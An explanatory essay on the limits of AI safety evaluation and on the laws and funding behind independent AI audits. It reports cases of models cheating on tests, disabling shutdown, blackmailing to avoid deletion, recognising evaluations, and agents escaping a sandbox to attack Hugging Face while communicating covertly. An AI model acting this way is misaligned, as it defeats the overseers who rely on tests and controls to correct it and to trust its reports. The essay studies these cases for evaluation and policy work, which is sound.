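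Licensing the engineers who build AI models would not settle who should evaluate them. Sharma lets the board decide whether testing counts as AI engineering, and she would exempt researchers who do not build products for the public, an exemption that might cover most of METR's staff. Her argument is also more convincing for the COVID-19 tools than for frontier models. Many of those tools failed because their makers ignored methods that competent statisticians already knew, and a licensing examination could test whether applicants know those methods. People who evaluate frontier models disagree about which methods would reveal a danger, so examiners would have trouble deciding which answers were correct.

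Better methods might improve evaluators' work but weaken their claim to special treatment. American courts used to defer to architects and engineers much as they did to doctors, and Choi describes how that changed as the science of building improved. In a 1953 California case, an architect testified that builders customarily placed rafters 24 inches apart, while those in the disputed roof were 36 inches apart. The court was more persuaded by a formula for the load the roof could bear.

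## AI safety evaluation: what tests can show about causes

The formula in the rafter case worked because engineers understood why roofs give way, so they could calculate a safe load for a roof nobody had built. Evaluators of AI models cannot calculate how a model will behave in a situation they have not tested. They can watch it attempt thousands of tasks, but they seldom know what inside it produces the results. A score on its own, like a count of cholera deaths, records what happened but not the cause, the mechanism or the remedy.

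### From a score to a judgement about risk

Suppose a model breaks into 30 of 100 simulated company networks. The result applies only to those networks, with the tools and instructions the evaluators supplied. Anyone who concludes from it that the model is too dangerous to release must assume that real networks resemble the simulated ones, that the model would behave the same way outside the test, and that the developer's safeguards would not stop it. They must also decide how much harm is acceptable, which a test cannot determine. Researchers at Anthropic similarly write that an alarming transcript from one of their audits should change people's view of the risk only to the extent that a similar situation could arise in real use and the model would act the same way there.

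A low score is as hard to interpret as a security tester's failed attack, and the model may also have held back. The Anthropic researchers admit that when one model misbehaves less than another, they may not have found the set-up that would make the first one misbehave.

The score also doesn't show why the model acted as it did, and the choice of remedy can depend on the reason. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such behaviour, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. The transcript could look nearly the same whether the model was only trying to make the program run faster or was trying to escape monitoring. A simple filter that asks a person to approve deletions should be enough in the first case, but in the second the model would look for a way round it.

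### Three answers from one set of tests

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calculates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures, assuming that the model succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. A strong model completes nearly all the short tasks, so the estimate of *h* depends heavily on a small number of long ones.

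GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task it planted code in its interim submissions to reveal the hidden tests that determined its score, and in another it extracted hidden source code that stated the expected answer. METR (2026) detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same software. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted these attempts.

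| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Estimate lies far outside the range the tasks can measure |

An invented example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a model attempts ten very long tasks, solves two honestly, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 40 percent if evaluators drop the five tasks, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. Under the last rule, the model is still above 50 percent on the longest tasks available, so evaluators have to extrapolate beyond their results to estimate where the curve crosses 50 percent.

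Each rule for scoring cheating measures something different. Counting cheating as failure suits an employer who wants honest work, but it can understate a model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it properly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with a real skill, finding holes in tests, but METR timed people on a different skill. Models probably cheat most on tasks they find hard, so dropping the tasks where they cheat would make them look more capable than they are. METR also had to decide what counted as cheating and then detect it, and it thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

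METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research, because other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities together suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This is a sensible way to judge a model when direct measurement has failed, but the trend is least reliable as evidence when a model departs from it, which is when a warning would matter most.

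### Does the test measure the right thing?

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the thing it claims to measure. The term comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe a personality trait directly to check a score against it. Instead, they ask whether the questions cover the whole concept, whether the score predicts what people later do, and whether it agrees with other tests of the same trait but not with tests of different traits. METR's tasks were meant to measure skill at software work, but for GPT-5.6 Sol they partly measured skill at finding weaknesses in the tasks.

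*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the review of 445 tests that found so little use of statistics, also looked at construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to. For the review, 29 experts read papers that introduced new tests of language models. Only 53 percent of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. About 78 percent defined what they wanted to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Tests of alignment often had this problem, since people disagree about what "harmlessness" is. Fewer than 10 percent of the tests used complete real-world tasks, and more than a quarter took at least some of their questions from material that was easy to get.

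A convenient source of test questions can subtly mislead researchers. For example, some researchers test models on problems from a mathematics competition that bans calculators. These problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score does not show that a model can solve the same problems with large numbers.

The review covers conference papers up to 2024, only 8 percent of them on alignment, and leaves out the tests that developers run privately before releasing a model. Two reviewers who independently examined the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, at about 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The percentages are therefore approximate, but they would have to be very wrong for the practice they describe to look sound.

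### Models that recognise the test or the user

Language models can often tell that they are being tested, much as patients in the AZT trial tasted their capsules to find out which group they were in. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Apollo Research and MATS, a research training programme. The study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the study.

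A model may recognise a test without acting differently in it. In August 2026, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, including researchers at Transluce, looked for a change in behaviour by varying the user instead of the test. They used 280 real or invented identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They put each user's name, email address and occupation where Anthropic's programming tool would normally supply such details, then gave Claude the same questions for every user, all unrelated to who was asking.

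The average differences were small. When the user appeared to be a well-known person in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had just said it would, and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve hard problems. It marked answers 0.11 points lower out of 10. The differences were much larger for some individuals. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own conduct fell by 5 points, and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. With the linguist Emily Bender, it was 14 points more likely to do so. The researchers stress that these results cannot be used to judge the people themselves, and they found no evidence that anyone had sought special treatment.

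Askell's name lowered the stated confidence of 22 of 24 models from six families, not just Claude, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. In the main experiment, the models' written reasoning mentioned the user's identity in fewer than 1 percent of trials, so an evaluator who read all of it would have missed most of the effect.

These results are easy to overstate, partly because the researchers ran a pilot and then expanded the tasks in which the user's identity seemed to matter. They dropped a task in which a model judged whether transcripts contained cheating and the user's identity made no detectable difference. They also mostly measured models' predictions about themselves rather than their behavior in serious work, and models refused borderline requests outright about as often for famous people in AI as for everyone else. Still, many safety tests use invented people and companies,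 so if a model treats real ones differently, its passing result may not hold outside the test.

Only the identity changed between trials, so the study gives good evidence that the identity caused the difference, but it does not show how. The researchers find it puzzling that the effect centres on particular people, since no company is likely to have trained for it.

When a model can tell it is being tested, evaluators also can't be sure that an improved score is reassuring. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason at length about its test environment, and OpenAI reported cases in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR took some comfort from this, because the ease with which OpenAI caught the misbehaviour suggested that it would also catch something worse. METR wrote, with good reason, that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much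 less, since they could have learned to avoid detection.

### Changing one thing at a time

Evaluators can learn much about what causes a model's behaviour without looking inside it, by changing the situation and running the test again. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten cases of worrying behaviour in which closer study suggested a less sinister explanation. In one, models disabled a shutdown mechanism so they could finish mathematics problems. This behaviour, which looked like self-preservation, disappeared once researchers made clear that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority. In another case, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who planned to delete it. The rate of blackmail fell from 86 percent of runs to 18 percent when researchers removed a line telling the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals.

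In the second example, one line in the instructions accounts for most of the blackmail, but the model still blackmails people in almost a fifth of runs, which needs a further explanation. Even a "benign" motive may not be reassuring. The essay mentions models that appear to treat a test as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences, but such a model would do the same damage if it mistook a real company's network for part of the puzzle.

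The essay also describes a full investigation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, which had to add an automatic check to some software but was blocked by old errors in the code. In 13 percent of runs it bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors, and in its reasoning it often mentioned how much work fixing them would be. It cheated less when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. It never advised someone else to leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the instructions. The investigators then let it choose how closely a reviewer would examine its work. It did not choose the narrower review more often after cheating, so they found no substantial evidence that it was hiding anything, though they added that it might have recognised the test or been confused by it.

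### Evidence from inside the model

Interpretability researchers mainly study a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Their simplest tool is a probe, a small statistical model used to look for a piece of information in those numbers. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues used probes to look for a difference in activations between test prompts and ordinary ones. Across 15 models, from 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters, the difference grew predictably with model size.

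A probe can show that a model's activations contain information about testing, but not that this information affects the model's answers. Researchers can check for an effect by adding or subtracting the relevant pattern while the model is running and seeing whether its behaviour changes, a method called steering. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed patterns associated with fake or suspicious content during tests of misbehaviour, according to the system card, the company's safety report on the model. The model misbehaved more in some cases, so those patterns had probably contributed to its good results. Even then, it misbehaved no more than other recent models.

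This is stronger evidence about a cause than a transcript can provide, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced it. But evaluators still have to interpret what a pattern in the activations represents. A model that notices fake content may be recognising a test or a fraudulent email, and suppressing the pattern would affect both. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, found a similar difficulty in Qwen3-32B. Sometimes its reasoning suggested that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its limits. The compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher with reasoning of the first kind. An evaluator who suppresses "test awareness" as though it were one thing could therefore make the model either more or less compliant.

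Scale is another problem. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that most interpretability work deals with a single step of computation or piece of reasoning, whereas an AI agent may take thousands of steps. It also raises the possibility that one process in a model drives an action while another represents disapproval of it. Researchers could then describe both processes correctly and still have no simple answer to what the model wanted.

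### Two explanations of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published an explanation in August, and a team from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a separate one the same day.

The outside team mainly explained what the agents were trying to do. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that many agents had tasks that could not be solved as set and had begun looking for a general way to cheat. These agents shared what they learned through a channel they were not supposed to have. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be looking for information about how the test was scored so that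 they could trick the scorer. They had misunderstood the scoring, and the effort gained them nothing.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a broadly similar account of the events and also discusses their origins. It names four patterns: cheating to obtain a reward, persistence with apparently impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and a readiness to adopt other agents' goals. Ninety-three percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from a group that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI also reviewed its training records and found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded some of this behaviour. The company thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of training that allowed agents to work together.

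Only OpenAI had the evidence for this second part. Wijk and colleagues reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, but their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. They also could not change one condition and run the main model again, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they gave much of it to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken a small part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and they tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about.

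OpenAI's explanation is plausible and not especially flattering to OpenAI, which is some reason to believe it. But a rise in the behaviour during training does not show that the rewards caused it, and the company wrote only that they "may have contributed". A better test would be to remove the suspect episodes from the training data, train the model again and see whether the behaviour goes away. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had proposed such experiments, along with access to training data and the models. Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to check its account this way.

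OpenAI later built a test of how often a model would compromise the systems around it. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. This suggests a practical safeguard but doesn't explain why the model behaved badly.

### Remedies found by trial

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner went much further in looking for remedies without first explaining the fault. They had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them on a model, checked its scores on several published tests and tried again. They also had to preserve most of the model's general ability.

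The automated researchers found methods that significantly reduced all ten. For deception, Anthropic reports that they closed 85 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. A model that started at 60 out of 100 would therefore reach 94 with the automated researchers' methods and 68 with the human researchers' methods. Starting the agents with ideas from experienced researchers did not help.

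Chen and colleagues checked whether the agents had merely taught the model to pass particular tests. They used a test the agents had not used, and simulated conversations in which another program tried to provoke misbehaviour. They also applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements carried over in each case, so teaching to particular tests is unlikely to explain the whole result.

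All of these checks judge the model by its behaviour in tests, so they could miss a model that had become better at recognising tests. The title's limit to "well-characterized" failures also matters, because the agents could improve only what someone had already learned to measure. The navy's lemon juice prevented scurvy, but the navy later replaced it with limes because it did not know why lemons worked and could not predict that limes would work less well. A developer that does not know why a training method reduces deception will have similar trouble predicting which change to the next model will undo that effect.

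*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if developers train AI research agents to satisfy human reviewers, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are worst at catching. Agents that share training may also make the same mistakes, so ten agreeing results could provide little more evidence than one. The errors in the Hugging Face investigation suggest that the concern is realistic, although they do not show how often such errors would affect a study with clear numerical scores.

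### Is behaviour enough?

Snow's counts of cholera deaths gave people good enough reason to stop drinking from the dirty stretch of the Thames thirty years before Koch announced that a bacterium caused the disease. Evaluators who rely on behaviour can make a similar case. One successful break-in proves that a model can break in, whatever goes on inside it, and controlled comparisons can identify causes that a developer can act on. OpenAI locked the main model away without needing a theory of its agents' motives.

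A test is weaker evidence when it finds nothing wrong, because a model, unlike a bacillus, may behave differently when it recognises an evaluator. A clean result therefore supports releasing a model only if there is another reason to think it will act the same way when it believes nobody is testing it. If a model is too weak to do much damage, that may be reason enough, and METR relied largely on this for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it will not be enough for a much more capable model.

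If authority over AI safety strictly required knowing how the models work, nobody would qualify, since no group understands the mechanisms of a frontier model well enough to predict its behaviour from them. Developers would go on releasing models in the meantime. Interpretability researchers could not do the work by themselves either. They need to observe a change in behaviour to know that the pattern they suppressed had any effect, and even a complete description of a model's workings would not settle how much risk a government should accept.

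A narrower demand is more persuasive. An evaluator can raise an alarm based on behaviour alone, but anyone who declares a very capable model safe should have evidence that does not depend on the model behaving normally during a test. That evidence could come from activations, training records or monitoring the model in ordinary use. METR took a similar view on whether future models might simply be getting better at evading monitoring. It wrote that tests before release could not settle this without deep access to a developer's internal systems.

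## AI safety evaluation: how law, money and access divide the work

Outside evaluators need a developer's consent or a legal requirement to get the deep access that METR wants. By autumn 2026, Illinois was the only US state to have passed a law requiring frontier developers to hire outside auditors, and the requirement does not begin until 2028. Most evaluators still depend on companies for access to the models they test, and many also for income.

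### Audits in Illinois, auditors in California

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026, after the state House had passed it by 110 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. From 1 January 2028, these developers must each publish a framework describing how they will recognise and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. They must also hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

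These auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that they must be free from financial conflicts. To qualify, an accounting firm would probably have to hire machine-learning evaluators, while a research group would have to learn auditing or work with an accounting firm. Levi and colleagues mention no official who approves the auditor beforehand, so the developer is apparently the first to judge whether an auditor is competent.

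Lawyers differ slightly on what the auditor must check. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Act's obligations. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, describes an audit of compliance with the section on frameworks. On either reading, the auditor checks whether the developer followed the rules and does not necessarily retest the model.

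The Act gives evaluators a separate, smaller role. Illinois makes developers hire someone to check their compliance, but lets them decide whether an outsider tests the model. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report that includes how much outside evaluators were involved, even if none were.

California has regulated AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, the first, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. Auditors list any certifications they hold, describe their services in up to 500 words and name the standards they follow, but they don't take an examination.

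The law bans unregistered AI audits only when they assess the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A researcher who tests whether a model can break into a network, and gives no opinion on legal compliance, would apparently not have to register. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that testified on the bill, describes the law too broadly, as a ban on all unregistered AI audits.

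The second law creates a higher rank of assessor, the "independent verification organization". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency will give this designation to auditors that have demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must write the criteria by 1 January 2028. Companies, universities and nonprofits can all qualify. The working groups that advise the agency must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, but the agency must also align its criteria with existing audit and assurance standards as far as practicable.

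Developers do not have to use a designated organisation, although an early version of the bill gave them a strong reason to. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that if someone sued over an injury caused by a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Legislators removed this protection, and under the final law an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but does not decide it. Designated organisations may still find customers because of Illinois, since a developer could cite California's designation as evidence that its auditor is competent.

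New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report serious incidents and publish safety plans, but not to hire an auditor. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates wanted mandatory audits in New York's law and in California's earlier law on frontier developers, but the provision was dropped from both. Virginia's legislature has asked one of its commissions to recommend how the state should license AI auditors.

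The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would put testing requirements into federal law. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that members of both parties supported it, and that one of them was still calling for a committee vote in September.

The European Union's rules are closer to how evaluators see their work. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to evaluate them for large-scale risks, and a voluntary code of practice describes how they can comply. Companies that sign the code also agree to have qualified independent outsiders test a model, unless it is comparable to one already shown to be safe enough or a proper search finds nobody qualified. These evaluators need expertise in the particular risk and experience of testing models, but not an auditor's licence. The European Commission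 can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

| Rule | Must a developer use an outsider? | Who may do the work | Who approves them | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | An independent auditor with expertise in frontier safety | The developer chooses | 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Anyone who registers and follows the rules of conduct | A state agency keeps the register | 1 January 2029 |
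| California SB 813 | No | Auditors with demonstrated expertise in AI risk | The same agency designates them | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No rule | Nobody | 1 January 2027 |
| EU code of practice | Yes for companies that sign, with exceptions | Independent evaluators who know the risk | The developer chooses | August 2025 |

### An easier route for accountants

AB 1405 sets rules for registered auditors on independence, competence and the contents of a report, but accountants and accounting firms licensed in California can satisfy them by following their profession's standards instead. This exemption also covers any further standards of independence or competence that the agency adopts later. If the agency concludes that an accountant has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures.

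The accountants' code requires competence, so a firm could not properly assign people who knew nothing about AI. But the profession decides what competence means, and it has far more experience of judging competence in work on company accounts than in work on language models.

California's accountants had asked for something similar. *Building Trust in Emerging Systems* (2026), a briefing from their state association, CalCPA, offers lawmakers a "plug-and-play" framework that already has licensing, ethics rules and regulators. It urges them not to weaken confidence by admitting providers without comparable standards, and warns that moving before methods have matured could undermine the purpose of assurance. The warning is sensible, although a delay would also give accountants time to acquire technical skills that their competitors already have. California gave accountants a convenient way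 into the work, but not everything they wanted, since other people can still register.

### "Auditor or evaluator"

The White House accord leaves open which profession should assess AI companies' controls. President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page document on 29 September 2026. According to National Law Review, it sets out four layers of checks. Companies are to monitor their models during training and use, and an internal team is to check whether the controls work. An independent outside "auditor or evaluator" then assesses the controls, and an independent board committee oversees the reports.

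Suppose a company has an alarm meant to sound when a model tries to break into a computer system. An auditor would look for records showing that staff had investigated each alarm and dealt with the cause. An evaluator would try to make the model break in without setting off the alarm. Both would assess whether the control operates as intended, as the accord calls for. But even perfect records of past alarms would not reveal break-ins that the alarm had missed.

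A company can keep its promise by hiring either. As Desai complained, the accord does not define the assessor's qualifications or independence. It also prescribes no testing methods and does not require companies to publish the results. It has no legal force, although the signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn its steps into law later. The vague wording probably made it easier for six competitors to sign.

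About three in four Californians told a Carnegie Endowment survey in spring 2026 that the government should require testing of advanced models. This is strong support for testing, but it gives lawmakers little help in choosing among the groups that want to do it.

### Who pays

Independent evaluators commonly sign contracts with the companies whose models they test. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators were telling her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wondered what the evaluators were leaving out of their reports to keep their access and contracts.

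METR avoids part of this problem by relying on donations. It does not take payment from OpenAI or other developers for evaluating their models, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. An unpaid evaluator has no fee to lose by criticizing a developer, but the developer can still cut off its access. Donors may also influence which dangers a group studies, even if they have no say in what it finds.

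Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares paid AI audits with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that packaged mortgages into bonds paid agencies to rate the bonds, and could go to another agency if they expected a better rating there. An agency that insisted on a low rating risked losing the bank's business. Investors relied on the ratings, and many highly rated bonds later failed.

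The comparison fits a developer that mainly wants a reassuring document to show customers. It fits less well when a developer wants to find out what its model can do because overlooking a danger can harm the company, as OpenAI discovered when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Even then, the developer may prefer to get the results in private.

California's new laws prohibit the most blatant conflicts of interest. A designated organisation may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The organisation may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again, which was the problem with credit ratings. AB 1405 also bars auditors from checking their own work and from seeking a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards, but the final version lets them apply as soon as the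 audit ends.

Siegel-Singh would prefer companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. Evaluators would then lose less by annoying one developer, as long as the developer could not also choose who tested its models. Someone would have to assign the evaluators and decide how much to pay for each job, and the companies would have good reason to try to influence those decisions. Illinois already lets a state agency divide the cost of administering its Act among large developers, but each developer still hires its own auditor.

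### A report and a certificate

Accountants have also tried sharing the work with technical testers. Desai reports that the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) has announced a joint offering with AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents. The offering combines a SOC 2 examination, which accountants already use to report on data security, with AIUC-1 certification, which adds quarterly technical tests of a company's AI agents.

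For a company that sells a customer-service agent, the accountant might check who can change the agent's instructions and whether staff followed the procedure for approving changes. A technical tester might pose as a customer and try to make the agent reveal another customer's address. Frequent retesting is useful because the company could replace the underlying model between the accountant's reports, and a trick that failed on the old model might work on the new one.

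In Abbott's terms this is a division of labour, and it lets both sides avoid the question of who reaches the overall conclusion. The buyer receives a report and a certificate and has to work out what the two mean in combination. Desai calls the offering promising but adds that better methods cannot guarantee a credible result if the assessors lack expertise or independence. Its scope is also limited, since testing a customer-service agent every quarter would reveal little about whether the underlying model could help someone design a weapon.

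### Working inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models and proposed placing outside evaluators in frontier companies to verify the slowdown. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei promised evaluators at Anthropic access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Evaluators with such access could investigate questions outside the agreed scope of the METR and Redwood team's work on the Hugging Face incident, such as how training had produced the agents' behaviour.

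Auditors may need more than access to documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need to talk to the staff. He also thinks the audit team should include someone able to check each role on the development team. Few organisations could assemble such a team, particularly when AI companies want to hire the same people.

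Chiodo and the law professor Lilian Edwards both worry that evaluators who work at a company every day may find it hard to criticise staff who have become friends. These evaluators get a desk and a badge, and go out for drinks with the staff on Fridays. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

There is some evidence for this concern from banking. American regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, to review its supervision, and he found that its examiners had often been too deferential to the banks. Those examiners had the backing of a public authority with legal powers, which evaluators at Anthropic would lack. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would reduce the problem of friendships, but evaluators would keep leaving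 just as they had learned how a company's systems worked.

Publication is another source of disagreement. Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information from a report, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. Edwards expects redaction to become "a political and commercial question, not a technical one."

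Some redaction is necessary, because a report on how a model broke into a bank should not teach readers to do it. The "proprietary" category is more worrying, since a company could apply it to almost anything about how it trains its models. Letting evaluators say publicly whether the missing material affects their conclusions would be a partial safeguard. AB 1405 includes a related rule for ordinary registered auditors, who must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access they had. But they give that report to the company, and the law does not require the company to publish it.

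In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for evaluators to have full editorial control and the same access as a company's safety staff, and for companies to admit several evaluation groups instead of one. Admitting several groups would make it harder for a company to depend on a friendly evaluator, but it would also give more outsiders access to valuable secrets. California Governor Gavin Newsom has asked a group of experts to recommend in November 2026 whether the state should require embedded evaluators and whether it should set standards for an adequate audit.

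### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, and his colleagues proposed four "AI assurance levels" in the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*. AAL-1, the lowest, is a time-limited audit with restricted access, much like the outside testing that developers already arrange. Higher levels require more access and less reliance on what the company tells the auditor. At AAL-4, checking would be continuous and rigorous enough to detect deliberate deception, so that governments could rely on it in an international treaty. The paper proposed AAL-1 as the general starting point for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

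The levels describe how much confidence an audit deserves, not how safe the model is. An AAL-4 audit could establish with great confidence that a model is dangerous, while an auditor working at AAL-1 could find nothing wrong because they saw very little. Customers could use the levels to compare two developers that had both promised an "independent assessment", but they would be misled if they took a higher number to mean a safer product.

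A level means little if the auditor is incompetent, so supporters of audits usually want accreditation too. Accreditation already exists for one kind of AI audit. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization published requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems, and national accreditation bodies can assess certifiers against them. Such a certificate shows that a company manages AI according to a standard. It would be much harder to accredit someone to judge whether a frontier model could escape its developer's control, because evaluators still disagree about methods.

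### The case against licensing too early

A licence for auditors could make poor methods harder to abandon. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls AI assessment an open technical and policy problem. If examiners require a particular test, auditors may keep running it after models have learned to recognise it, because following the rules would protect them from blame.

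Matt O'Shaughnessy, who co-wrote that paper, adds that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only because the law requires it. Assessors may then find it harder to persuade a company to make deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan, by contrast, fears that without strong legal requirements companies will test their models mainly for show. Both could be right, because a law can force a reluctant company to admit an auditor without making it want to learn from the audit.

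Legislators can avoid some of this by regulating auditors' conduct before their methods. A rule against auditing your own work is useful whichever tests turn out to be best. AB 1405 mostly takes this approach, and requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available."

Registration might also shut out small groups and critics. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If 100 auditors split the full cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year, which a large accounting firm could easily afford but a small nonprofit might not. Legislators have since changed the bill considerably, and the state may pay part of the cost, so the fees could be much lower.

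Critics can still test models on their own account, because the law defines an auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party. The greater risk for these critics is losing influence, if officials and customers come to trust only registered auditors. The agency's website must state that registration is not a state endorsement. But auditors must display their registration number in every advertisement for covered audits, and some customers will probably mistake the number for an endorsement.
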